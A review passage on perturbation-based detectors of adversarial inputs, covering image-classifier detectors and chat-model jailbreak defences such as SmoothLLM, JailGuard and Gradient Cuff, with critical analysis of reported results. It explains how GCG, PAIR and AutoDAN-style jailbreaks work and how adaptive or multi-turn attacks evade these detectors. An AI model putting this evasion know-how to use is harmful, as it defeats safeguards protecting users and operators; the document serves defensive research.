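The logit-layer test, named after the logits or raw class scores, does disturb the image. It applies one or more learned transformations, which start out changing nothing. Training on ordinary images adjusts them to alter the hidden layers while leaving the output nearly the same. For one transformation, the score is

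LT = log(H_out × output change) − log(hidden-layer change)

where H_out is the entropy of the original class probabilities, which is high when the classifier is undecided. The output change is the squared distance between certainty in the original label and the new probabilities. In a two-class task, new probabilities of 90% and 10% give 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If the original label's probability falls to 40%, the output change is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. For the same entropy and hidden-layer change, the second image scores higher by log 36, or about 3.6.

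To combine the two tests, the detector finds each score's percentile among ordinary images and converts it to the matching value of a standard normal variable. It then squares both values and adds them to get a score called RLT. The 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96 and the 2.5th becomes −1.96, so either one adds 3.84 to RLT. RLT therefore rises for unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones.

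The defender can train the detector without attacked images but must fit it separately to each classifier. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the detector has about 1.5 times as many parameters as the classifier.

On CIFAR-10, Yun and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.96 or more against attackers unaware of the detector. On ImageNet, they report 0.976 for the fast gradient sign method, nearly 1 for projected gradient descent and 0.912 for Carlini–Wagner. These figures need some caution because the paper's CIFAR-10 results for AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, don't match. The paper states an AUROC of 0.9999, but a separate table for the same classifier and attack limit gives a detection rate of 88.9% at a false positive rate of 5% and only 93.9% at 50%. A detector with those rates can't have an AUROC above about 0.96. The two results must come from different conditions or contain a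 mistake, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Adaptive attacks did much better. With a limit of 8/255, an attack designed to both fool the classifier and lower RLT succeeded on more than three-quarters of the images the classifier had originally labelled correctly, at a false positive rate of 5%. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks on the detector remain to be tried.

Combining RLT with an adversarially trained classifier raised the defence's success rate to 93% of images. In a separate adaptive test, another adversarially trained classifier withstood 55.9% of attacks on its own and 83.1% with the detector. If the classifier and detector had failed independently, the combined figure would have been 88.1%, so the attacks that fooled the classifier were harder than average for the detector to catch.

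### An image and its neighbours

*Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes BEYOND, a method that measures shifts in a second network instead of the one it protects. The second network is self-supervised, meaning it learned from unlabelled images. It was trained to produce similar representations for different versions of the same image, such as rotated or recoloured ones.

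BEYOND creates 50 altered versions of each incoming image, called neighbours, and runs two tests:

- The label test counts how many neighbours the second network places in the class that the protected classifier gave the original image.
- The representation test counts how many neighbours stay close to the original in the second network's representation, as measured by the cosine.

BEYOND flags the image if either count is too low. Setting the thresholds requires only ordinary images. The second network also needs a small classification layer, which requires labelled ordinary images.

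As noted earlier, if the defender adds the same η to every input, a linear model's representation shifts by the same amount for ordinary and attacked inputs, because h(x + η) − h(x) depends only on η. The shifts can differ when the change depends on the input. For example, a rotation changes each image differently and also rotates the attacker's pattern, and masking a word removes whatever the attacker put there.

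He and colleagues use this in their theoretical argument. They treat the second network as approximately linear near the image and assume that an ordinary image's neighbours stay very close to it. Let a be the length of the change the attacker's perturbation causes in the representation, and b the length of the change it causes after the image has been altered. The attacked image must then be at least a − b from its neighbour. If a = 10 and b = 4, the gap is at least 6. If the attacker's perturbation keeps its full effect after the alteration, a = b and the guaranteed gap is zero. The argument therefore depends on the alterations weakening the attack, which an adaptive attacker will try to prevent.

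Against attackers unaware of BEYOND, with a limit of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, the detection rates were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 86.2% | 89.8% | 61.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 82.8% | 85.9% | 89.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 91.5% | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| AutoAttack | 93.4% | 90.9% | 84.3% |

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes. The lower ImageNet results may be partly due to the second network's mistakes. It labelled only 68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 81% for the protected classifier. The two networks will therefore often disagree about ordinary images, and the label test has to allow for these disagreements to keep false alarms at 5%.

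He and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks on BEYOND have conflicting goals, because an attack needs a large perturbation to fool the label test on many neighbours but a small one to keep the representations similar. The gradients for the two goals should therefore cancel. Their measurements support this only weakly. With a step size of 0.01, the gradients conflicted at 49% to 56% of pixels. If a conflict means that the signs differ, two unrelated gradients would conflict at about half of all pixels.

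They also tried Orthogonal-PGD, an attack that chooses its steps so that progress against the classifier doesn't undo progress against the detector. Yun and colleagues later ran it against RLT and compared the results. The table gives the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images on which each defence held, either because the classifier was right or because the detector flagged the image:

| Attack limit | False positive rate | BEYOND | RLT |
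|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (about 2.5/255) | 5% | 88.4% | 75.4% |
| 0.01 (about 2.5/255) | 50% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| 8/255 | 5% | 13.8% | 33.7% |
| 8/255 | 50% | 48.2% | 80.8% |

Both defences work reasonably well against the smaller perturbations. At 8/255, neither gives much protection unless it flags an unacceptable number of ordinary images.

BEYOND also has practical drawbacks. For ResNet-110, it adds about 12 times as many parameters as the classifier has, and it must process 51 images for every one it receives.

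### Attacked or merely unusual?

Ordinary inputs can also produce each of these signals. A photograph that could show either a wolf or a husky lies near a decision boundary, so a small disturbance may change its label. A blurred or damaged image may be hard to reconstruct because the recovery networks were not trained on such images. Masking one word of a five-word message removes a fifth of its text, which may cause a large shift even if the message is harmless. A detector trained only on ordinary inputs learns what is normal in its sample, so it may also flag unusual inputs that are not attacks.

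Yun and colleagues tested this directly. They set the RLT threshold for a 5% false positive rate on clean CIFAR-10 images and then altered harmless images in five ways. With a new threshold for each kind of change, the false positive rate returned to about 5%:

| Harmless change | False positive rate, original threshold | False positive rate, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
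| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

At the original threshold, the detector flagged 85% of images attacked with the fast gradient sign method and nearly as large a share of pixelated images. In a separate test using random noise that hadn't changed the classifier's answer, the false positive rate stayed below 5% when the noise changed pixels by up to 8/255 but reached 17.5% at 32/255.

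Raising the threshold removes the excess alarms but also lets more attacks through, and Yun and colleagues don't report how many attacks RLT still catches at the new thresholds. A defender would also need to know which kind of image is arriving to choose the right threshold. A photo service receives sharp, noisy and pixelated images together, and an attacker could pixelate an image to get a looser threshold.

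Ambiguous inputs are less well tested. The logit-layer score rises with the entropy of the class probabilities, so it will tend to be higher for ordinary images the classifier is unsure about. Removing this score lowered the test's average AUROC from 0.98 to 0.80. None of the five changes in the table specifically selects ambiguous images. A suitable control would compare attacked images with ordinary ones on which the classifier is equally unsure. BEYOND needs a similar control because its label test depends on two networks agreeing, and they are likely to disagree more often about ambiguous images.

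For text, Tuck and Verma report no control for length or ambiguity. Length probably doesn't explain the average difference between ordinary and attacked texts in their data, because word substitution hardly changes a text's length. But variation in length could still cause false alarms after deployment. The only change of dataset they tested was between film reviews and business reviews, and a detector trained on reviews might behave quite differently on two-line messages.

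In *Searching for Internal Symbols Underlying Deep Learning*, Lee and Vijayan (2024) grouped recurring hidden-layer patterns in image classifiers and scored how well an image's patterns matched its predicted class. Ordinary images that the classifier got wrong had lower scores than those it got right. They propose using the same patterns to detect adversarial inputs and out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data).

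Despite the overlap, a detector designed for out-of-distribution inputs may not work on adversarial ones, or vice versa. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, 2024) tested 16 out-of-distribution detectors against adversarial attacks and noted that most studies of such detectors had neglected these attacks.

Whether the confusion matters depends on what the service does with a flagged image. If it sends the image to a person, flagging pixelated or ambiguous images may be useful, because the classifier is more likely to be wrong about them. If it blocks the sender for attempting an attack, it penalises someone for having a poor camera.

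### When the model changes

A detector that uses a classifier's hidden layers depends on how that classifier represents its inputs. If the operator replaces the classifier, the new one may represent the same image quite differently, even if it produces the same classifications.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their detector on three sets of small images: CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN, which contains house numbers. The detector takes pooled vectors from four stages of a classifier, converts each to 128 numbers and learns which relationships between the four indicate an attack. It needs attacked images for training. They transferred it between two ResNets in both directions, and from a ResNet to MobileNetV2, a network from a different family. All the attacks in the final tests targeted both the new classifier and the detector, with perturbations limited to 8/255.

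The old detector had an average AUROC of 0.299 when reused on the new network without adaptation. A new detector trained from scratch on that network reached 0.840. The proposed method, GraphRectify, reached 0.877. It keeps the part of the old detector that compares the four stages and trains only the part that translates the new network's representations.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute the AUROC of 0.299, which is worse than guessing, to the mismatch between the networks. The attacks probably contributed too, since they were designed to lower the detector's score. Separating the two effects would require a test using attacks that ignore the detector. The MobileNetV2 result of 0.141 is also an unfair test of reuse, because the layer sizes didn't match and the researchers had to fill in part of the detector with random weights. The two transfers between ResNets are better evidence, and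 their AUROCs of 0.444 and 0.311 are also below 0.5.

When adapted with 1% of the new training set, GraphRectify scored 0.764, below the 0.789 from training from scratch. With 5%, it scored 0.878. It also requires running the old classifier alongside the new one, which adds a second network's computation to every check. At its standard threshold, GraphRectify was correct on 70.8% of images.

GPS transferred between models much better than GraphRectify. Its F1 score fell from 0.886 to 0.827 when Tuck and Verma trained it on RoBERTa and tested it on DeBERTa, and rose from 0.852 to 0.880 in the other direction. The attacks in that experiment were not designed to evade the detector, so the two methods weren't compared on equal terms. GPS may also transfer better because its recurrent network receives only shift distances and gradient sizes, never the representation itself. Two language models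 may use entirely different coordinates, but a cosine distance of 0.03 means the same change of angle in both. The normal size of a shift can still differ between models, so even this kind of detector needs its false positive rate checked on a new sample of ordinary inputs when the model changes.

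## Does the method work on prompts to chat models?

A chat model usually either refuses or answers a forbidden request, although it doesn't sort prompts into classes. A successful jailbreak prompt gets an answer to a request the model would otherwise refuse. According to the fragility hypothesis, such a prompt lies close to the boundary between refusal and answer, so a small perturbation should restore the refusal. An ordinary prompt should get an answer with or without the perturbation. Most tests of this idea check the model's replies for refusals and don't measure the representation shift directly.

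### Why a jailbreak might be fragile

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, base the hypothesis on how attackers find jailbreaks. Automated attacks start from a request the model refuses and keep revising it until the model complies. Lin and colleagues infer that successful prompts are thinly scattered among failed ones, so a slight change should turn a success back into a failure. They expect that failure to be a refusal because the model refused the original request.

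The inference from rarity to fragility is weak. Very few random sentences are about beekeeping, but a typo in one that is doesn't change its topic. A better reason to expect fragility is that many automated attacks stop at their first success, which leaves the prompt only just past the boundary between failing and working. That reason wouldn't apply to a prompt that someone has refined until it works reliably.

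The second inference can also fail. A perturbed prompt may confuse the model into giving a harmless or meaningless reply. The attack has then failed, but a detector that looks for refusals will miss it because the model didn't refuse.

Some evidence from models' internal activity supports the hypothesis. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed refusals across layers and tokens and found a sparse pattern of activity that leads up to them. The pattern often persisted when an attack suppressed the refusal signal at the end of the network. If an attack only suppresses a refusal that is already forming, disturbing the attack could allow the model to refuse.

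### Random changes and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, proposed an early defence of this kind:

1. The defender makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a few per cent of the characters in each.
2. The model answers every copy, and an automatic judge decides which replies are jailbreaks.
3. The defender takes a majority vote and returns one of the replies from the winning side.

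SmoothLLM is designed to defend against attacks such as GCG, which automatically appends an optimised, mostly meaningless suffix to a request. Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna, an open chat model, and 51% against Meta's Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies of the prompt and randomly replaced characters in each.

GCG uses about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, while SmoothLLM rarely needs more than 20 per prompt. Robey and colleagues conclude that the attacker does most of the computation. However, the defender has to run these extra queries on every prompt from every user, not just the attacks.

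The vote makes a fragile prompt's failure nearly certain, but it can also hide weaker signs of fragility. Suppose the defender makes ten copies, the outcomes are independent, and five refusals are enough to block the prompt. The last column shows a stricter rule that blocks the prompt after a single refusal:

| Prompt | Chance of refusal per copy | At least five refusals in ten | At least one refusal in ten |
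|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile jailbreak | 80% | 99% | practically 100% |
| Sturdier jailbreak | 30% | 15% | 97% |
| Ordinary prompt | 1% | practically 0% | 10% |

The stricter rule catches the jailbreak that is more robust to perturbation, but it also blocks a tenth of ordinary prompts. Any detector that perturbs a prompt many times and flags it if the model refuses even once has the same trade-off.

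Robey and colleagues calculate how often the vote should succeed by assuming that a suffix stops working exactly when at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this assumption rarely holds in practice and replaces the fixed limit with a probability.

SmoothLLM was less effective against fluent attacks. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting a request in ordinary language, still succeeded about half as often as it did without the defense on Vicuna and GPT-4, although its success on GPT-3.5 fell by a factor of 29. Random typing errors hardly affect the meaning of a role-play scenario. In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time against SmoothLLM, the worst result in its group. They suggest that SmoothLLM mainly stops suffix attacks.

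Changing more characters would disrupt more attacks, but it also damages ordinary prompts. Vicuna's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions fell from 77.4% to 71.9% when 5% of the characters were changed in each of 20 copies of the prompt. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) therefore argues for changes that preserve the prompt's meaning.

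### Comparing the replies

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) checks whether a model's replies disagree, rather than whether it refuses. It makes eight variants of a prompt by inserting punctuation, inserting a mask symbol (mostly into the sentences that seem most important) or translating the text. The model answers all eight. JailGuard then averages the word vectors in each reply and flags the prompt if these averages differ too much.

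This approach can also catch prompt injections, which may change the model's task without involving a refusal. For example, hidden text might make a spam filter answer "not spam". If a small change breaks the injection, the filter will answer "spam" for some perturbed copies and "not spam" for others.

On 4,000 attacks and 6,000 harmless prompts, JailGuard caught 86.1% of the attacks, and 80.6% of its alarms were correct. It therefore flagged about 830 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 14%. Zhang and colleagues chose the types of change and the threshold using 70% of the same data, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

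Translation and synonym replacement caused more false alarms than most other changes because they slightly altered the meaning of harmless prompts. Rewording may change a prompt's meaning even when it is intended to preserve it, which limits how far it can replace random typing errors as a way to perturb prompts.

### Gradient Cuff

In *Gradient Cuff*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) measure how sharply the chance of a refusal varies with small changes to a prompt. Because chat models sample their replies, the same prompt may get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. Hu and colleagues define a prompt's refusal loss as the probability that the model doesn't refuse it. If a prompt gets two refusals in ten attempts, its estimated refusal loss is 0.8.

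The detector has two tests:

1. The model answers the prompt N times, and the detector searches the replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". If more than half the replies contain one, it rejects the prompt.
2. Otherwise, the detector adds a small random vector to the embedding of every token and collects N more replies. It repeats this with P different vectors and uses the results to estimate the gradient of the refusal loss. If the gradient is longer than a threshold, it rejects the prompt.

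The detector can't calculate the gradient exactly, because sampling words and searching for phrases aren't smooth operations. It estimates the gradient from the differences between refusal losses:

g(x) = average of [(f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ] · u

Here f is the estimated refusal loss, u is a random vector and μ, which is 0.02 in the experiments, sets the size of the disturbance. (The paper's formula has a sum where this one has an average, but the gradient lengths it reports match the average. The choice doesn't affect the decisions as long as the threshold uses the same scale.)

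Each token vector in Vicuna-7B has 4,096 numbers, so a random vector u has a length of about √4,096 = 64. Suppose the original prompt gets no refusals, nine of ten random vectors don't change that, and the tenth produces five refusals in ten replies. The gradient estimate then has a length of about 0.5/0.02 × 64/10 = 160. That is above the threshold of 131 that Hu and colleagues report for Vicuna, but well below the 429 they report for Llama 2.

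The estimate's length is greatest, at about 1,012, when the original prompt never gets a refusal and every disturbed version always does. For GCG prompts, the median length was 1,013 on Llama 2 and 876 on Vicuna. Tiny random changes to the embeddings therefore restored the refusal almost every time, which is strong evidence that GCG prompts are fragile.

For other attacks, part of the signal could come from random variation in sampling. Suppose the model refuses a prompt 20% of the time, whether or not its embeddings are disturbed. The number of refusals will still vary from one set of ten replies to the next, and this variation alone typically produces a gradient estimate of about 180, enough to reject the prompt on Vicuna. The second test may catch some prompts only because the model sometimes refuses them, which is a useful warning sign but not evidence of fragility. Repeating the test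 without disturbing the embeddings would show how much of the signal comes from sampling alone.

### What Gradient Cuff catches and what it costs

Hu and colleagues tested six attacks, with the threshold set to give a false positive rate of 5%. On Vicuna-7B, the average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 25.7%. A reply counted as a success if it contained no refusal phrase. When GPT-4 judged the replies, the rate fell from 46.4% to 13.0%, so many of the replies without a refusal phrase weren't harmful.

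The results behind the average differ widely between attacks. The table gives the share of attack prompts on Vicuna-7B that ended in a refusal, whether from the defence or from the model itself. AutoDAN and TAP, like PAIR, produce readable prompts. The perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability.

| Attack | Gradient Cuff | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
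| GCG | 89.2% | 55.6% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 49.2% | 0% | 1.4% |
| PAIR | 69.4% | 24.8% | 24.4% |
| TAP | 57.0% | 43.0% | 18.0% |
| Encoded requests | 100% | 90.8% | 43.0% |
| Translated requests | 81.1% | 33.8% | 53.6% |

The perplexity filter caught every GCG prompt without any perturbation, so the main reason to use a perturbation test would be to catch fluent attacks. Gradient Cuff did much better on these than the other two defences, but it still missed half of the AutoDAN prompts.

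SmoothLLM's figures look worse here than in Robey and colleagues' experiments, partly because Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained no refusal phrase. By that count, 58.7% of attacks on Vicuna succeeded against SmoothLLM, compared with 23.5% when GPT-4 judged the responses. Hu and colleagues explain that many requests lost their harmful meaning when SmoothLLM changed their characters, so the model answered them harmlessly instead of refusing. For these prompts, the changes destroyed the request rather than restoring the refusal, which isn't quite what the fragility hypothesis predicts.

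Gradient Cuff needs N(P + 1) replies, or 110 with the standard setting of N = P = 10. Generating replies in batches saves time, and in one test ten times as many queries took only 1.3 times as long. Batching doesn't reduce the computation, though, and a service with 100,000 prompts a day would have to generate up to 11 million replies. If the defender can generate only a few more replies, using more random vectors is better than collecting more replies per vector. Going from 10 to 40 replies raised the average detection rate by 13.7 percentage points when the extra replies came from more vectors, and by 2.6 points when they came from more replies per vector.

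The false positive rate on Vicuna was 3.4%, measured on 100 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chat models. Hu and colleagues had removed toxic and incomplete prompts first. (Erase-and-check, a defence that deletes parts of a prompt and checks what is left, rejected 86% of the same prompts.)

They also tried three adaptive attacks. An adaptive version of GCG searched for suffixes that would still work after random changes to the embeddings. It reduced the median gradient length on Vicuna from 876 to 636, still far above the threshold, and the refusal rate barely changed. Adaptive PAIR was simpler, requiring only the defended model's replies, and worked much better on Vicuna, where it lowered the refusal rate from 69.4% to 35.6%. It had no effect on Llama 2.

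### Searching for a refusal

Lin and colleagues' detector searches for a change to the embeddings that makes the model refuse, and flags the prompt if it finds one within a fixed number of tries. Yu and colleagues' search used the opposite rule and flagged images that were hard to move to another class.

To learn which changes work, Lin and colleagues first changed single numbers in the embeddings of jailbreak and ordinary prompts, trying strengths from −30 to +30 in steps of 0.05. That makes about 1,200 strengths for each number they tested. They compared several choices:

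- **Layer.** Changes to the embeddings worked best. Changes to hidden layers had to be very large and seldom caused a refusal, especially in deeper layers.
- **Token.** The last token of the prompt was the most effective target. Tokens from the fictional part of a prompt worked slightly better than the most harmful words, which did about as well as random tokens. The final detector uses the last token and random ones.
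- **Position within the embedding.** No single number mattered more than the others, and changing up to 20 at once was no better than changing one.

The weak result for harmful words suggests that a jailbreak's success doesn't depend on a few suspicious terms. The last token is a plausible target because the reply starts from there.

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, changes with a strength above about 20 often produced gibberish. Below that, refusals and unchanged answers were interleaved, so a strength of 6 might cause a refusal, 7 might do nothing and 8 might cause a refusal again. Lin and colleagues had expected weak changes to have no effect, moderate ones to cause refusals and strong ones to produce gibberish. If the boundary between complying and refusing were flat, moving steadily in one direction would cross it at most once. The size of the smallest change that works is therefore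 a poor guide to how deep a prompt lies in the region where the model complies, and a search that skips a few values can miss a refusal.

When Lin and colleagues took the successful changes and replaced each altered embedding with the nearest real token, a few tokens kept appearing. For Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, the token was "aquarium" in 59% of cases. The detector therefore first moves the chosen token towards each of these "anchor" tokens in four steps. If that fails, it tries random strengths and narrows the range whenever it gets gibberish.

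Most refusals appeared within the first 16 tries, and Lin and colleagues report detection rates of up to 90% after 50. The search can stop once it finds a refusal, but it uses every try on an ordinary prompt. Most of the computation therefore goes to harmless requests, although the detector may not need to generate full replies to recognise a refusal.

### Detection, false alarms and transfer

The table gives detection rates for three of the five attacks that Lin and colleagues tested, and false positive rates on two standard sets of ordinary instructions. AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest attack in their comparison, combines several strategies for writing readable jailbreaks.

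| | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG detected | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| PAIR detected | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo detected | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| AlpacaEval instructions flagged | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| IFEval instructions flagged | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The perfect score against PAIR on Llama 2 means little, because PAIR's success rate against that model was already zero in the main comparison.

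The low false positive rates are impressive because a single refusal is enough to flag a prompt. If every ordinary prompt had a 1% chance of refusal on each try, a search with 50 tries would flag 39% of them. Most ordinary prompts must therefore almost never be refused under these changes.

The results against AutoDAN-Turbo fit less well with the claim that jailbreaks are inherently fragile. Lin and colleagues write that their exhaustive search always found a change that caused a refusal, whatever the attack. Yet the detector missed between a third and a half of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts. Either the faster search misses many of these changes, or the exhaustive search covered too few of the difficult prompts.

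GuardReasoner, a separate model that reasons about whether a prompt is safe, caught more AutoDAN-Turbo prompts than Lin and colleagues' detector on two of the three models and the same share on Llama 2, but it flagged 38% of the AlpacaEval instructions and 24% of the IFEval ones. Most services would find it unusable at those rates, so Lin and colleagues' detector offers a better compromise on this data.

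For the adaptive test, Lin and colleagues ran PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo against the defended models. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate rose from 26% to 33% on Vicuna, from 10% to 17% on Llama 2 and from 29% to 30% on Qwen2.5. PAIR's stayed at 4% or below. The increases are small, but both attacks are general methods that learn from the defended model's replies. A stronger test would reward prompts that still get an answer after the anchor-token changes. Hu and colleagues tried something similar with GCG suffixes and failed, but a readable prompt may be easier to make stable.

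The detector needs access to the model's embeddings, which outsiders don't have for commercial models. To get around this, Lin and colleagues run the search on an open model, convert the altered embeddings into words and send the altered prompts to the commercial model. They flag the original prompt if the commercial model refuses any altered version. With one altered prompt for each original, this caught 18% of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts on GPT-4.1 and 22% on Gemini 2.5. With many altered prompts, it caught 56% and 76% of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts, and 71% and 83% of PAIR prompts.

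This suggests that the weakness isn't confined to one model's embeddings. But sending many altered prompts also gives an ordinary request more chances to be refused, and the transfer results include only detection rates, not false positive rates. The false positive rates measured on the open models can't be used instead, because replacing whole words changes a prompt differently from adjusting one number in an embedding.

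### Reading the hidden layers once

Single-pass detectors avoid these repeated replies. They run the prompt through the model once and classify it from the model's hidden layers before the model writes anything. They don't perturb the prompt or depend on the fragility hypothesis.

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) takes the representation of the prompt's last token at each of several layers. At each layer, the detector finds the most similar representations among about 65,000 labelled examples and calculates the share that are attacks. It averages these shares across layers and flags the prompt if the average is above a threshold. For example, if 4, 5 and 3 of the 5 most similar examples at three layers are attacks, the average is 0.8.

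They compared it with their own version of JailGuard and with GPT-4.1 Mini, which they simply asked to classify each prompt. The table gives the results for text:

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Prompt injections missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 39% | 32% | 0.5% |
| SALLIE on Gemma 3 | 20% | 25% | 6% |
| JailGuard | 12% | 80% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 7% | 1% | 0% |

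JailGuard caught more jailbreaks than SALLIE but missed most prompt injections. It took a median of 12.9 seconds per prompt, while SALLIE needed between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds for 1,000 tokens. The timings come from different computing set-ups, so the exact ratio isn't reliable, but JailGuard's eight generated replies will always take much more computation than SALLIE's single pass. The comparison of error rates somewhat favors SALLIE, because Azov and colleagues tuned its thresholds but used JailGuard's original ones.

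Asking another language model to judge the prompt gave the best results on text. It did better than both kinds of detector, even though it requires neither perturbations nor access to hidden layers. It does require running a second model, which an attacker may also be able to fool.

SALLIE needs labelled attacks and is sensitive to changes in its inputs. Azov and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged at most 0.1% of harmless prompts in one dataset, but with those thresholds the Gemma version flagged 6% of harmless text prompts in the test data.

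In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) disturbed the model instead of the prompt. They identified the layers where jailbreak and harmless prompts looked most different, and skipped those layers when they showed strong signs of an attack. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. They used a version of Llama 3.1 with its safety training removed, so the experiment tests whether skipping layers disrupts a harmful reply, not whether it restores a refusal that an attack has suppressed.

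### Harmless prompts that look harmful

A harmless question about killing a frozen computer process or about poisons in a detective novel may be so close to what the model refuses that a small perturbation could trigger a refusal. Such prompts are the hardest test of the fragility hypothesis, because small perturbations might affect them as easily as they affect jailbreaks.

The false positive rates for Gradient Cuff and for Lin and colleagues' detector were measured on ordinary instructions. Most of these, such as requests for a poem or a list in a certain format, give a model little reason to refuse. The rates are therefore likely to be higher on sensitive but legitimate questions about medicine, crime or computer security.

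*What Intermediate Layers Know* shows how misleading it can be to test on ordinary prompts, though its detector is of a different kind, measuring whether the model's uncertainty about the next token tends to rise or fall as a prompt goes on. At a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, the best version of this measure separated harmful requests from ordinary ones with an average AUROC of 0.941 on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and 0.759 on Gemma.

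When *What Intermediate Layers Know* used harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the averages fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436, meaning the harmless prompts tended to look more suspicious than the harmful ones. The measure apparently responds to how a prompt is built, regardless of whether it is harmful. The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful prompts got past any model's safety training, so a detector can score well on this data by recognising a style of request without identifying successful jailbreaks.

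The detector in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* is better protected against this problem because the paper sets the threshold using XSTest, a collection that includes harmless prompts with alarming wording. The detection rate is therefore measured at a threshold that already accounts for difficult harmless prompts, though this doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate on real traffic.

Tests based on the model's own replies may be less likely to flag harmless prompts that contain suspicious words. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for a list of wines with letters "as bullets". A language model used as a detector flagged it, apparently because of the word "bullets", while JailGuard didn't. If the protected model treats the word as harmless, small changes to the prompt shouldn't affect its answer much. This advantage disappears when the protected model could either answer or refuse.

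### Fluent prompts and long conversations

There is strong evidence that optimised suffixes are fragile, but much weaker evidence that fluent prompts are. In Hu and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, SmoothLLM blocked none of the AutoDAN prompts and Gradient Cuff missed half of them. Lin and colleagues' detector missed between 32% and 48% of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts. AutoDAN and AutoDAN-Turbo are different attacks and were tested on different models, so these results don't show whether Lin and colleagues' detector is better than Gradient Cuff.

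The difference may come from how each prompt works. A suffix relies on an exact sequence of tokens, so replacing a few can break it, while a role-play scenario relies on its overall meaning and can still work after rewording. Large changes to the meaning might restore the refusal, but they would also change the answers to ordinary prompts.

Attackers can also make a prompt more stable, as they can with images, but no norm ball limits their changes. If the model refuses 30% of a prompt's perturbed copies, the attacker can keep rewriting the prompt until that share is close to zero. Adaptive PAIR's success against Gradient Cuff on Vicuna is a small example of this.

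Multi-turn conversations are a further difficulty because an attacker can build up to a harmful request over many messages, or divide it into questions that each seem innocent. The experiments described here used single prompts, and Azov and colleagues list multi-turn conversations as future work. The defender would have to decide whether to perturb the latest message or the entire conversation. If the latest message is just "go on", perturbing it alone will probably reveal little.

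The argument for fragility is also weaker in this setting. Lin and colleagues expect a disturbed jailbreak to revert to a refusal because the model refused the original request. But when an attacker asks a series of innocent questions, the model may never have refused any of them. Disturbing the messages would then not restore a refusal, so a detector of this kind could miss the attack even if it checked every message.

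### Newer models and real services

Almost all these results come from models far behind the leading ones of late 2026. Vicuna and Llama 2 date from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 are from 2025, and Lin and colleagues tested them only through transfer.

Gradient Cuff's perturbation test was about as effective on Llama 2 as on Vicuna, which is easier to jailbreak. The test, which disturbs the embeddings, stopped 61% of the attacks that got past Llama 2's own refusals and 63% of those that got past Vicuna's. The average refusal rate for attacks was higher on Llama 2 (88.3%, compared with 74.3% on Vicuna) because an earlier test, which relies on the model's own refusals, had already stopped 69.8% of attacks on Llama 2 and 29.6% on Vicuna. Better safety training could make perturbation tests more effective by giving them a stronger refusal to restore, but these results don't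 show that effect.

Better training also changes which attacks still work. In AI4I's tests of frontier models, the successful attacks were mostly prompts that a second model had rewritten after a refusal. These resemble PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo more than GCG, so near-perfect detection of GCG suffixes is probably weak evidence that the method works on current models. The results for fluent attacks are better evidence, though much weaker models wrote those prompts.

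A company that runs its own model has the access these detectors need, but the published results come from fixed sets of prompts, not live services. At a false positive rate of 3.4%, a service that receives 100,000 ordinary prompts a day would wrongly reject 3,400 of them. The company could reduce both false alarms and computation by perturbing only the prompts that a single-pass detector flags. But an attacker would then only need to evade that first detector, even if perturbing the prompt would shift the model's representations a lot.

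## What can be guaranteed for every input within a bound?

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran one strong attack against seven defences for chat models, using full knowledge of each defence. On Llama-3-8B, the four defences that always treat a given prompt the same way stopped none of the attacks. The three that alter the prompt at random, including SmoothLLM, seemed to stop between 64% and 82%. Chen and colleagues doubt those figures because the attacker could add 20 tokens, which is enough to change what a request means, so true robustness should be low. The randomness probably kept the search from finding adversarial prompts that still existed.

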